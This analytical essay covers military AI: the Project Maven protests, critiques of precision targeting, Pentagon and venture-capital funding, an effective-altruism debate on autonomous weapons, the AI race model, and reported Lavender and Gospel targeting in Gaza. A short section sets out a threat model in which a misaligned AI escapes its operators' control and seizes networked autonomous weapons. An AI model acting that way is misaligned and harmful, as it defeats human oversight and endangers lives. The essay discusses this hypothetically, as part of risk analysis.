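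The signatories asked Google to end the contract, to develop no military technology, to keep its users' data out of military operations, and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. They came from both sides of the later disagreement. The anthropologist Roberto González and the AI scholar Kate Crawford signed, but so did Toby Walsh, who had announced the 2015 letter with Stuart Russell, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who later became a leading voice on catastrophic risk. One signatory listed the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency as his employer.

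At least one prominent safety organisation, the Future of Life Institute, publicised the letter. Its *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* (2018) quoted Suchman's fear that Maven would increase "profiling and guilt by association" and invited readers to sign. The institute also argued that a company helping an army with a harmless problem cannot ensure that the army will not later use the same program to kill. This argument does not depend on any view about militarism or superintelligence.

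Russell's reasoning did not rule out work like Project Maven. In 2017 he had accepted military AI for surveillance and intelligence analysis, which is roughly how Google described Maven. His argument about mass killing does not apply to software that speeds up analysts, as long as each drone still needs a pilot. The Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge covered lethal autonomous weapons, so a researcher could have signed it and continued to label drone video. Suchman and her co-authors wanted to rule out both autonomous weapons and work like Maven.

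### Hitting the mark and choosing the target

Defenders of Maven said that more accurate recognition would spare noncombatants. Suchman replies that hitting the chosen target is different from choosing the right one. She argues that officials use their success at hitting targets as evidence that they chose the right ones, and that no improvement in hitting targets can make up for doubts about whether they are the right ones.

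A weapon can hit its targets precisely even when many of them were wrongly identified. Suppose that drones watch a district of 10,000 adults, of whom 100 are fighters. Software correctly flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilians, which gives 90 fighters and 495 civilians. If an army then fires one missile at each of these 585 people, and each missile kills only its target, the army can report perfect precision even though about 85 percent of the dead are civilians.

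In this example, more precise missiles kill more civilians. If 5 percent of the missiles had missed and landed harmlessly, about 470 civilians would have died instead of 495. Only better identification reduces civilian deaths. If the software wrongly flagged one civilian in 1,000 instead of one in 20, about 10 civilians would die along with the 90 fighters. Real armies do not attack everyone a program flags, and a real missile that misses may well kill a bystander, so precision has some humanitarian value. The example shows only that a report of precise strikes is not evidence of who died.

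Suchman's figures come from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of 3,341 people killed by American and allied drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. Of these, 52 (1.6 percent) were known high-value targets, 190 were children and 534 were other civilians. The remaining 2,565, more than three-quarters of the total, were described only as "other".

The 1.6 percent figure is not a success rate, because a fighter can be a lawful target without being a senior commander. From these figures alone, the share of the dead who were lawful targets could be anywhere between 1.6 and 78 percent. For Suchman's argument, the width of that range matters more than any estimate within it. John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, suggested in 2012 that no weapon had ever distinguished terrorists from civilians more effectively, but nobody could have checked that claim without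 knowing who most of the dead were.

Better software solves this problem in the example, but the example assumes that somebody already knows which 100 people are the fighters. In a war without uniforms, analysts often infer who is a fighter from patterns of movement and communication. Suchman quotes an executive at the arms company Northrop Grumman saying that where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". Software trained on analysts' labels learns to reproduce their guesses, so if those guesses are prejudiced, a high score means that the software reproduces the prejudice accurately.

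She also cites a 2010 American attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, that killed 23 unarmed civilians. Drone crews had watched them on video, but the political scientist Lauren Wilcox argues that clearer pictures are unlikely to correct such mistakes when viewers already feel that the people on screen are dangerous. Schmidt raised a more technical problem in 2017, saying that a learning algorithm needs an enormous number of examples and that terrorism is "very rare". Techniques have improved since then, but more capable software still needs a reliable source of correct answers.

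Suchman concludes that there is "no technological solution to this problem". That is convincing for people whom analysts identify by their behaviour, but less so for tanks and radar stations, where an inspector can establish what the object was and count the software's mistakes. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), Maven could reportedly recognise a tank only about 60 percent of the time in good weather in 2024, and 30 percent in snow. Those results are bad, but engineers know how to improve results like these.

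### Who pays and who gains

Critical scholars point to money and institutions to explain why governments keep paying for the promise of precision, even if that promise is doubtful.

Since 2016, the Pentagon has allocated at least $75 billion to programmes that use AI, according to a Brennan Center count that excludes secret programmes. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, as the Department of Defense is now called, puts the latest total request at $1,450 billion, far more than any earlier request. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that more than $70 billion would go to drones and defences against them. The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times the $225.9 million it received the year before.

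However, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that only $1 billion of the group's request was in the base budget. The Pentagon was counting on about $350 billion from a separate spending bill, which leading Republicans had dismissed by the summer. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of that $350 billion into regular funding, for many purposes besides drones. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that without the extra money the department would give up some traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). The $54.6 billion is therefore better evidence of the Pentagon's priorities than of its future spending.

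Palantir and Anduril each earned just over $900 million from defence in 2025, a record for both. Cloud companies can gain from every camera and sensor by storing the data and running the models. The Pentagon is spending as much as $9 billion on data centres and computing. Phenomenal World (2026) adds that technology firms are seeking military contracts partly because they have struggled to make AI profitable.

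González, who teaches at San José State University, described the growing ties between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon in a 2024 report for Brown University's Costs of War project. These ties are not entirely new. Drawing on the report, Elke Schwarz notes that Lockheed, an arms manufacturer, was Silicon Valley's largest employer until the 1990s. In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025), she argues that the military used to tell the industry what it needed, but investors now try to reshape the military around what they have to sell.

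Schwarz starts her explanation with how venture capital works. A venture fund buys stakes in young companies and has to repay its investors within about ten years. Most of the companies disappoint, and Schwarz cites an estimate that 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of the returns. If a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies and hopes to multiply its money by five, an ambitious but normal target, it needs $500 million back. Six companies then have to supply $300 million of that, an average of fifty times what the fund paid for each stake.

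Selling a start-up to a traditional arms manufacturer normally returns only one or two times the investment, which is too little for its investors. The start-up has to grow quickly until it can sell shares to the public, but the military can take two years to sign a contract. Investors therefore have a strong reason to change how the military buys. Schwarz describes how they have hired more than 50 former Pentagon officials and lobbied for faster purchasing with less oversight. Palantir sued the US Army in 2016 for excluding it from a competition, won, and later secured an $823 million contract.

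Investors also need a persuasive story about the future. Start-ups warn of war with China and promise that AI will win it. Schwarz notes that a fund may sell its shares before anyone can tell whether either prediction was right. Her *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War* (2026) also suggests that an industry that relies on conflict for its returns becomes a source of instability itself.

The first part of Schwarz's case, about incentives and lobbying, is well documented. It is harder to show that investors caused the changes they asked for, because the war in Ukraine was pushing governments the same way. Investors have also had limited success so far. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that defence start-ups receive less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract spending, which counts against the idea that venture capital has captured the Pentagon.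 The article also calls on Congress to create a dedicated budget for AI software. It acknowledges that Lackey's company sells such software, which makes the article a small example of the lobbying Schwarz describes.

Suchman explains why the spending continues even when the technology disappoints. In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, published by Issues in Science and Technology, she treats AI-driven warfare as a sociotechnical imaginary, in this case a picture of a commander who can see everything through the "fog of war". Drones were supposed to provide that view, but they produced more video than anyone could interpret. The Pentagon took this failure as a reason to buy more technology and paid for software to interpret the video.

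### Basic research as enlistment

Suchman looked for the same pattern in universities, with David Gray Widder of Cornell and Sireesh Gururaja of Carnegie Mellon. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) studies the documents in which the Pentagon invites academics to apply for grants. Of the 46,175 calls for proposals that all US government agencies issued between late 2007 and late 2023, 9,292 came from the Department of Defense. The final collection consisted of the 7,187 of these that were in PDF format.

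There were too many calls to read closely, so they built a searchable database and used two other tools to choose what to read. One grouped calls with nearly identical titles, which revealed programmes that the Pentagon reissued year after year. The other was a topic model, a statistical method that sorts passages by the words that tend to occur together. They set it to find 40 topics. They then concentrated on three long-running programmes of "basic" research and on DARPA calls that mentioned AI, from a search that returned 101 results.

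Basic research is supposed to seek knowledge without a particular use in mind, and many academics regard it as a morally safe way to take military money. Widder and colleagues found that military funding calls often blurred the distinction between basic and applied research. One fellowship offered money for "blue sky" research but required it to be "related to long-term national security needs". An Army call for research on laser sensing mentioned "field artillery targeting" as a possible use. Applicants who want funding have to think about such uses, even if their work is mathematics.

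They call this process "enlistment" and say it works in both directions. The Pentagon steers researchers towards military problems, and researchers shape what the Pentagon believes technology can do. One programme's description of neuroscience changed accordingly. In 2016 the call mentioned connecting brains to machines to help soldiers recover from brain injuries. In later years the purpose was to integrate soldiers with AI systems.

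The calls also share a pattern of argument that Widder and colleagues call the "one small problem" caveat. An official praises a method, admits that it does not yet work in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix this, so each shortcoming justifies another round of funding. A 2021 call credited reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, with "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go, but expressed doubt that it would work on practical problems.

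This is a good description, but the habit isn't unique to the military. A medical research agency would also praise a promising treatment and pay somebody to find out why it fails in some patients. Some of the evidence also suggests that officials could be sceptical. In funding calls from 2017 and 2018, they complained of deep learning's "crippling fragility", and in several they forbade applicants to use it. The Pentagon became enthusiastic only around 2020. Widder and colleagues see this as AI's rehabilitation in the military imagination, without clear public successes in war to justify it. But one would also expect a funder to become more enthusiastic when it noticed a technology improving. Widder and colleagues also criticise officials for citing no evidence for a 2021 forecast that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years, but the forecast has held up well.

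The study has other limits, most of which Widder and colleagues acknowledge. They examined what the Pentagon asked for, not which projects it funded or what those projects produced, so they cannot say how much basic research ends up in weapons. They describe their reading as indicative rather than comprehensive. Basic and applied research together made up less than a tenth of the Pentagon's research and development spending in 2022, but Carnegie Mellon gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon. The university classed an autonomous military vehicle called Crusher as "non-weapons" research because it had not mounted any weapons on the vehicle.

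### Defence needs and civilian lives

A critic of this argument can accept every fact about funding and still say that countries need weapons. Ukraine's need for them came from Russia's invasion, not from start-ups trying to raise their value, and Schwarz writes that Ukrainian soldiers depend on a continued supply of weapons technology to survive. Suchman also grants that there are "valid reasons that military forces exist in today's world". Her proposed alternatives, de-escalation and negotiated settlements, might have prevented a war, but they are not much help to a country whose invader does not want to negotiate.

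The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, cites China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and complains that the armed forces have been slow to learn from modern battlefields. It notes that its proposed defence budget is 3.22 percent of national income, well below the Cold War average. Widder and colleagues instead compare the United States with other countries, saying it spent more in 2023 than the next ten combined. Both figures can be true, and neither settles whether a particular AI programme is worth buying. Ukraine's need for drones is a strong argument for supplying Ukraine, but it does little to justify software that picks out suspected militants in countries with which the United States is not at war.

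The strength of Suchman's argument about accuracy also depends on the kind of target. Ukrainian developers said in October 2023 that their drones could identify and attack 64 types of Russian "military objects" without an operator. Suchman doubts the assumptions behind such systems, but in 2015 she made an exception for non-human targets with very specific signatures, and some military equipment comes fairly close to fitting that description. Her argument is therefore weakest for the war in Ukraine, which provides the best case for military AI, and strongest for the drone campaigns for which the Pentagon first wanted Maven.

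The defenders' remaining claim is that better targeting would spare civilians. Suchman's answer, as Whitacre summarises it in *Lucy Suchman, "Artificial Intelligence & Modern Warfare"*, is that recognising someone as an enemy requires a familiarity with people's lives that a drone's camera cannot provide. This is good reason to doubt that the error rate will fall as far as the defenders hope. But it could fall somewhat, and if an army carried out the same number of strikes with fewer mistakes, fewer civilians would die.

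But the number of strikes is unlikely to stay the same. Robert Work wanted Maven to produce intelligence "at speed", and an army that finds targets faster can attack more of them. If software halves the share of strikes that kill a civilian by mistake, but the army triples its strikes, it will kill 50 percent more civilians.

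## The 2020 debate on whether autonomous weapons are an existential concern

Extra civilian deaths from faster targeting are a serious harm, but they do not endanger humanity as a whole. The difference matters to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of them prioritize risks of human extinction, and the movement's donors have funded much of the research on AI safety. By 2020 the Future of Life Institute had campaigned against autonomous weapons for five years, and its co-founder Anthony Aguirre had the strong impression that parts of the effective altruism movement doubted the issue's importance.

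Aguirre answered the doubters that November in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, a post on the movement's online forum. He said he had not seen their argument in any detail or in writing. A reader pointed him to two posts that made it, both by the same person, who also wrote a long critical reply to Aguirre. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) awarded Aguirre's post $300 as the second-best on the forum that month.

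### Aguirre's three reasons

Aguirre first excluded cyberweapons and software that helps people plan or identify targets, which would include Project Maven. He then sorted the remaining weapons by what they attack. Those that attack people worried him most. He was less concerned about weapons that attack crewed vehicles and bases, because their targets are more likely to be lawful. Among weapons that attack other machines, he considered automated ship defences uncontroversial but thought that very effective missile defences might upset nuclear deterrence. The ban he had in mind was therefore quite narrow and would not have covered the software that Suchman had opposed two years earlier.

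His first reason was that autonomous weapons offer practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Governing AGI safely, he argued, will require rival powers to cooperate, and the institutions for this will take time to develop and need something to build on. Existing bodies such as the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, leave out military matters to make agreement easier. Autonomous weapons raise many of the same difficulties as AGI, including races, secrecy, unpredictable behaviour and unclear responsibility. In both cases, the danger comes first from the systems' incompetence and later from their competence. Weapons also seemed the easiest place to start, because most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them and few companies yet profited from them. If all these premises hold, a treaty on weapons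 would be valuable even to someone who cared only about AGI.

The second reason was the mass-destruction argument Russell had made with *Slaughterbots*. The third was that autonomous weapons would make war more likely. They would make assassinations and small attacks more tempting, because the attacker would risk little and might be hard to identify. They would also unsettle the balance of military power and might start or escalate fights by accident. In a reply collected in *All of aaguirre's Comments + Replies*, Aguirre said that unless the weapons could replicate themselves, he expected them to cause a global catastrophe primarily through escalation to nuclear war, and he did not claim that swarms of drones would wipe out humanity.

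### Bogosian's defence of the weapons

The sceptic was Kyle Bogosian, who wrote on the forum as kbog. He published his first defence of autonomous weapons in response to the 2017 letter in which heads of AI companies asked the UN for a ban. He had served in a field artillery unit, and he disclosed that he had just started work on a research proposal for the Army Research Office, but said his opinions predated it. In a much longer essay, *On AI weapons* (2019), he concluded that the weapons were more likely to be good than bad, though with enough uncertainty that a reader could reasonably stay neutral.

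Bogosian made a good challenge to Suchman's point that a machine does not deliberate before it kills, arguing that soldiers seldom do either. In an artillery bombardment, an officer requests fire, a separate centre checks the coordinates for friendly troops and likely civilian harm, and the gun crews then shoot at people they cannot see. Nobody in the chain deliberates about whether the killing is moral. When innocent people die, the blame often falls on a commander who had poor procedures, and Bogosian thought it could fall on an engineer in the same way. This is a fair description of how armies work, but each person in the chain can still notice that something is wrong and stop, and an army that automated the whole chain would lose those chances to stop.

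Bogosian thought campaigners should worry less about accidents and moral dilemmas and more about who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle. He pointed out that soldiers who broke with their governments had helped the revolutions in Sudan and Armenia, and that weapons built to obey a ruler would not turn against him. This is close to the worry about dictators that Scharre shared, and to the critical scholars' concern with public control of armed forces. But Bogosian drew very different conclusions. He thought that campaigning took place mostly in Western democracies and would weaken them against Russia and China.

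### Wars that cost fewer soldiers

One of the oldest objections to armed robots is that governments will start more wars if fewer of their own soldiers die. Bogosian pointed out that the same argument would count against body armour, and he tried to work out how much more common wars would have to become for total deaths to rise. If half the people who die in a typical war are civilians, and machines replace all the soldiers, each war kills half as many people, so the number of wars would have to more than double. If three-quarters of the dead are civilians, it would have to rise by more than a third. He thought either increase unlikely.

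The calculation assumes that both sides automate, but in many recent wars only one side could have afforded to. For Iraq, Bogosian gives 4,800 deaths among the American-led coalition, 35,000 among Iraqi combatants and 100,000 among civilians. If machines had replaced every coalition soldier and nothing else had changed, total deaths would have fallen by only about 3 percent. An increase of less than 4 percent in the number of such wars would cancel that gain.

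Bogosian accepted that autonomous weapons could make such interventions more frequent, but replied that Western efforts to stabilise countries after an invasion do good at least half the time. Many critical scholars disagree. Readers who share their view have no reason to accept his conclusion about these wars, and improving the weapons would not resolve the disagreement.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues put this danger at the centre of *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, a position paper for the 2024 machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start a war. Small clashes between equally matched countries become more likely, and some could escalate. A country that attacks a weaker one faces less backlash at home. They place this risk ahead of superintelligence because it requires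 fewer assumptions about how technology will develop and no superhuman abilities. Both groups of researchers could easily accept this argument, because it concerns what governments will do with weapons that work as intended.

### Accidental escalation at machine speed

Aguirre argued that fighting between autonomous weapons might also start a war that no government wanted. An army wants to predict what its own weapons will do, but an enemy who can predict it too can exploit it. Designers therefore have to choose between simple rules, which make a weapon easier to control, and improvisation, which makes it harder to beat. Both sides also gain from reacting faster. Aguirre expected that the weapons would end up responding to each other in ways nobody can foresee, too quickly for people to step in.

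Simple software could behave like this, so the argument does not depend on AGI. Aguirre thought better AI would make the problem worse by making the weapons more adaptable and less predictable. He also cited Scharre's doctoral dissertation, which concluded that widespread fully autonomous weapons were "likely to undermine stability". Scharre's agreement gives the argument some added credibility because he had rejected much of the case in *Slaughterbots*.

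Bogosian accepted that escalation would probably get worse, but he expected other effects to soften it. A government can pay compensation for a wrecked machine more easily than for a dead soldier, so a clash between machines should be easier to settle. He compared such clashes to sudden stock-market crashes, which often pass without causing a recession. Fast reactions might also deter a surprise attack. The point about compensation is plausible for a skirmish between patrol drones, but less convincing if the machines were protecting a country's nuclear forces, because the government would then have more to fear than the loss of equipment.

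The two men then argued about how to estimate the expected loss of life. Aguirre put the deaths from a large nuclear war at between one and seven billion in the first year, and cited estimates of about 0.5 to 20 percent for its probability over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that probability by a tenth of its value, the expected loss would be between 500,000 and about 150 million lives. Bogosian preferred to multiply the middle values. Four billion deaths at a probability of 10 percent is an expected loss of 400 million, so autonomous weapons would add a tenth of that, or 40 million.

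Bogosian compared this with the lives that automation might save. About 87,000 people a year were dying in wars that involved states. If automation cut that by a quarter, it would save roughly 650,000 lives over three decades. He conceded that this was far less than 40 million, although he thought a 10% increase was too pessimistic. He also wrote that the nuclear risk now seemed "much more important" than some of the direct effects he had been weighing.

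He conceded more than he may have realised, because on his figures the saving of 650,000 lives disappears if autonomous weapons raise the probability of nuclear war from 10 percent to just 10.02 percent. Nobody can estimate a weapon's effect on nuclear war that precisely. If Bogosian is right that clashes between machines are easier to settle, a tiny reduction in nuclear risk would also be enough to justify the weapons. This doesn't show that Aguirre was right to oppose them, but it does show that effects on nuclear war outweigh almost everything else in this comparison. The best available reasons, including Scharre's, suggest that those effects are bad.

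### The race model

Aguirre's other route to catastrophe is an arms race in which competitors neglect safety for fear of coming second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard formal version of this idea, but it concerns AI development in general and does not mention autonomous weapons.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's victory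 as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its choice alone. They found that every team chooses

s = μ/(ne),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is therefore 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

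Two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5 because, at that point, a team would lose as much as it gained by cutting safety further. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, because the winner's AI has an even chance of working and the team gets nothing from a rival's success, so the gain is 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it also loses 0.005. If both teams shared any higher level of safety, either could gain by cutting its own. With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it loses less by making its AI riskier, and the teams settle at a lower level of safety.

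The race also becomes safer when μ is larger, because skill then matters more relative to risk-taking, and when enmity is lower, because losing is then less terrible. If e falls from 1 to 0.5 while μ stays at 1, two teams choose complete safety and five choose a safety level of 0.4.

Less obviously, with two teams and μ and e at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns its own capability. Bogosian cited this part of the paper in his 2019 essay to answer the worry that armies would develop AI in secret. He took it to mean that uncertainty about capabilities makes a race safer.

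The paper only partly supports him. Disaster is least likely when teams do not know even their own capability, but an army that hides its work from its enemies still knows what it has built. The relevant comparison is therefore between teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. For two teams with μ and e at 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent in both cases. When μ is 2, secrecy lowers the chance from 42 percent to 33, but when μ and e are both 0.5, secrecy raises it from 67 percent to 78. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams need for an agreement.

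The model fits weapons less well than it fits AGI. In the model, only the winner's precautions matter, because the first AI decides everything. In an arms race, many countries field weapons at the same time, and a careless army in third place could still start a war. An arms race also has no finish line after which the pressure stops. The general point about cutting corners probably still holds, but the formula does not apply directly.

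A weapons race could still affect AI development if the same organisations took part in both. In 2019 Bogosian thought this unlikely, because universities and technology companies did the leading research and no army was close to them. That argument was good then but is weaker now that frontier companies sell foundation models to the Pentagon.

### Where the rivalry comes from

In this model, Armstrong and his co-authors choose a value for enmity, e, and calculate what follows. They do not ask why the teams dislike each other, which is where a critical scholar would start. Peter Asaro of ICRAC put the question in the title of a 2019 paper, *What Is an "Artificial Intelligence Arms Race" Anyway?* If Suchman is right that talk of a race helps to create one, e depends partly on how often officials, executives and researchers tell each other that they are racing.

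Safety researchers have also noticed this problem. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) acknowledge the worry that describing AI development as a race may encourage one, and they mostly write "competition" instead. Aguirre complained in his 2020 post that people promoting rivalry between the United States and China were "feeding an arms race narrative". Suchman could have made the same complaint, though she would probably have named some companies as well.

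Armstrong and his co-authors also recommended reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova and colleagues show that companies could reduce it by promising in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner must donate half, and the companies regard those donations as half as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls from 1 to two-thirds, and two teams with μ at 1 raise their safety from 0.5 to 0.75. Ownership matters here, much as political economists would expect, though a promise about profits would do little to reduce enmity between two armies.

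In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether racing benefits even the country that races. They argue that it increases several risks for that country, that its benefits may be smaller than people think, and that it makes the opponent more likely to race too. They therefore reject the usual view that each country does better by racing whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If they are right, officials who believe they are trapped in such a dilemma have partly persuaded themselves of it.

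The trap can still be real. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Faster progress in safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour restraint. But even when safety research advances at nearly the maximum speed of AI development, there is still an equilibrium in which both firms race. The finding about patience connects the model to the critical scholars' work, because Schwarz's account of venture capital explains why some developers of military AI are impatient.

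The two approaches are therefore more compatible than the people who use them usually suggest. Critical scholars try to explain where enmity and impatience come from, and the models describe what happens once they exist. The two sides still disagree about how much of the rivalry would remain if people stopped talking about it. Talk of an arms race did not create Ukraine's enemy. Suchman's explanation is more plausible for rivalry over AGI between American companies, or between the United States and China, because that rivalry depends much more on what each side expects of a technology that does not exist yet.

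### A precedent for governing AI

Bogosian doubted that anyone would learn much about AGI from a weapons treaty. He asked what governments had learned from the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines and so already covers a crude kind of autonomous weapon. Aguirre answered that the Biological Weapons Convention was the better comparison. He thought it had made the world more stable without harming the biotechnology industry. The example is only partly encouraging, because the convention has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

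They also disagreed about what governments would learn from a ban. Bogosian wanted governments to learn to develop AI safely, and thought that armies overseen by ethics panels and international watchdogs would be good places to practise. Aguirre wanted governments to practise agreeing on which decisions they should never hand to machines. Both skills would be useful, but Bogosian's hope depends on armies having time to be careful, which an arms race would take away.

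If a company builds the first AGI for commercial or scientific purposes, a treaty among defence ministries may be the wrong kind of precedent. Neither of them could resolve this difficulty in 2020. Aguirre accepted the possibility, but replied that since nobody knew where AGI would come from, it made sense to prepare for several cases. The first reason in his post, that a treaty would be a rehearsal for governing AGI, therefore matters only to people who expect AGI, whereas the danger of accidental war does not depend on advanced AI.

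Aguirre's claim that weapons would be the easiest place to begin has held up worst. He wrote that few if any arms manufacturers were making money from the weapons a treaty might ban. Bogosian replied that defence companies could start supporting the weapons, and that the apparent ease of an agreement "will change in proportion to their battlefield utility". The war in Ukraine made the weapons useful, and the Pentagon now wants to spend heavily on them. This makes an agreement harder to reach but arguably more instructive for AGI, which powerful companies and armies will also back.

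### Weapons that a misaligned AI could use

In the scenario that sounds most like science fiction, an AI with its own goals takes over weapons that people have built. Bogosian argued that taking away one kind of weapon would hardly slow down a superintelligent system, because it could manipulate people, break into computers, invent new technologies or build its own robots. Safety researchers concentrate on ensuring that such a system does not have harmful goals, and a ban on drones would not help with that.

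This argument is persuasive for a system that can do all those things. It is less persuasive for an AI that can escape its operators' control but cannot build an army. A large stock of networked weapons that need no human crews would give such an AI an advantage, and it would be easier to stop if those weapons did not exist. How much this matters depends on how long AI stays at that intermediate stage, which nobody knows. Of all the routes, this one depends most on advanced AI, though human hackers could cause a smaller version of the same problem.

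Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* considers the opposite case, in which the drones themselves become a global catastrophic risk. He is responding to critics who had called *Slaughterbots* a distraction from the real danger of self-improving AI. His first condition for this case is that AGI arrives late relative to progress in manufacturing and narrower kinds of AI. Otherwise, presumably, a more powerful technology would overtake the drones before anyone had built enough of them. People who expect AGI within a few years therefore have a reason to worry less about the drones themselves, which may explain some of the indifference Aguirre had sensed. Rapid progress in AI since 2020 has made the condition harder to meet.

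### Weapons on the safety research agenda

Since the debate, AI safety researchers have mostly studied general-purpose models and the companies that build them, and autonomous weapons have not become a main subject of their work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, covers general-purpose AI. That excludes a drone whose software only recognises vehicles, however many people it kills. This limit is reasonable for a report that already has a lot to cover, and it is not a judgement that the weapons are harmless. But readers who treat the report as an overview of AI's dangers could easily get that impression.

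*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes an argument very close to Aguirre's, but about superintelligence itself. It warns that a race between the United States and China would leave less time to make superintelligent systems safe and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate. It adds that officials might accept a risk of more than 10 percent of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

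Weapons have had more attention outside formal research. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, covered automated warfare in *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*, an issue of its AI Safety Newsletter that came just after one on the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

In 2026, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, revisited its 2022 report on autonomous weapons. The report had cited a forecast of the chances of an autonomous assassination by 2025, and none occurred by then. But after the US military set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in April, Founders Pledge concluded that slaughterbots were no longer "just a distant spectre".

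Some of the neglect may have had a political motive. In a footnote to his 2020 post, Aguirre described an argument he had heard and considered "pernicious". The argument was that campaigning against autonomous weapons would antagonise the US government and military, and that safety researchers would then lose influence on other matters. He replied that limits on these weapons would serve American security, and that officials might fail to see this because AI experts had not told them. A critical scholar would go further and question the value of influence that researchers can keep only by staying silent about what the military does with AI.

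## AI targeting in Gaza and Iran

Aguirre left targeting software out of his 2020 case against autonomous weapons. Within six years, the Israeli military in Gaza and the American military in Iran had used it to choose thousands of targets. As far as outsiders know, a person formally approved the strikes in both wars, so the software counts as decision support and falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Critical scholars consider it central for that reason. They think the long debate about machines that act alone drew attention away from software that does most of the target selection before a person approves the strike. Fortune (2024) made a similar point about press coverage of military AI, which had mostly concerned "Terminator-style autonomous weapons".

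### How Lavender and Gospel reportedly worked

Most of what the public knows about the Israeli systems comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relies on six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine (2024) identified only by initials.

By their account, Lavender used surveillance data about almost everyone in Gaza. It looked for features shared with known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army set a cut-off score, and anyone above it became a potential target, including suspected militants of the lowest rank. An officer then approved the name. According to The Conversation, another program, called Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the list and alerted the army when they went home, often to their families. Aircraft then bombed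 the house.

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings instead of people. A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". In the 2024 article on the neglect of military data science, Weber writes that Gospel sometimes produced 50 targets a day, as many as human analysts once found in a year.

The Israeli military disputes this. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database, and that such systems are only tools for analysts. It also says that military lawyers review the targets, so a person is always in the loop. Weber finds the denial hard to believe because Palantir has announced that it will work with the Israeli military, but that reveals little about Lavender. She argues more convincingly that even a plain database of militants requires somebody to decide which traits make a person a militant,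 and that a vague definition will put innocent people in it. The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, because the army could truthfully call the database a tool for analysts even if officers accepted its names with almost no analysis.

### Twenty seconds for each name

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, by Abraham, reports that the Lavender software marked "as many as 37,000" Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. Several officers said the army knew that about 10 percent of Lavender's choices were wrong. In the article's best-known passage, quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was a man. The army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had picked him.

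Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. At 20 seconds a name, one officer working 40-hour weeks could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or a little over five weeks. At ten minutes a name, the job would have taken about 6,170 hours, or less than eight weeks for 20 officers. Ten minutes may still be far too little time to decide whether somebody should die. But an army of Israel's size could have found 20 officers, so it probably chose the 20-second pace.

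The error rate is much lower when measured against Gaza's whole population of roughly two million. If Lavender marked 33,300 militants correctly and missed few others, the 3,700 wrong names came from about 1.97 million people, which is fewer than two in every thousand. Most engineers would consider that a very good result, but because the program scans nearly everybody, even this low rate puts thousands of innocent people on a list.

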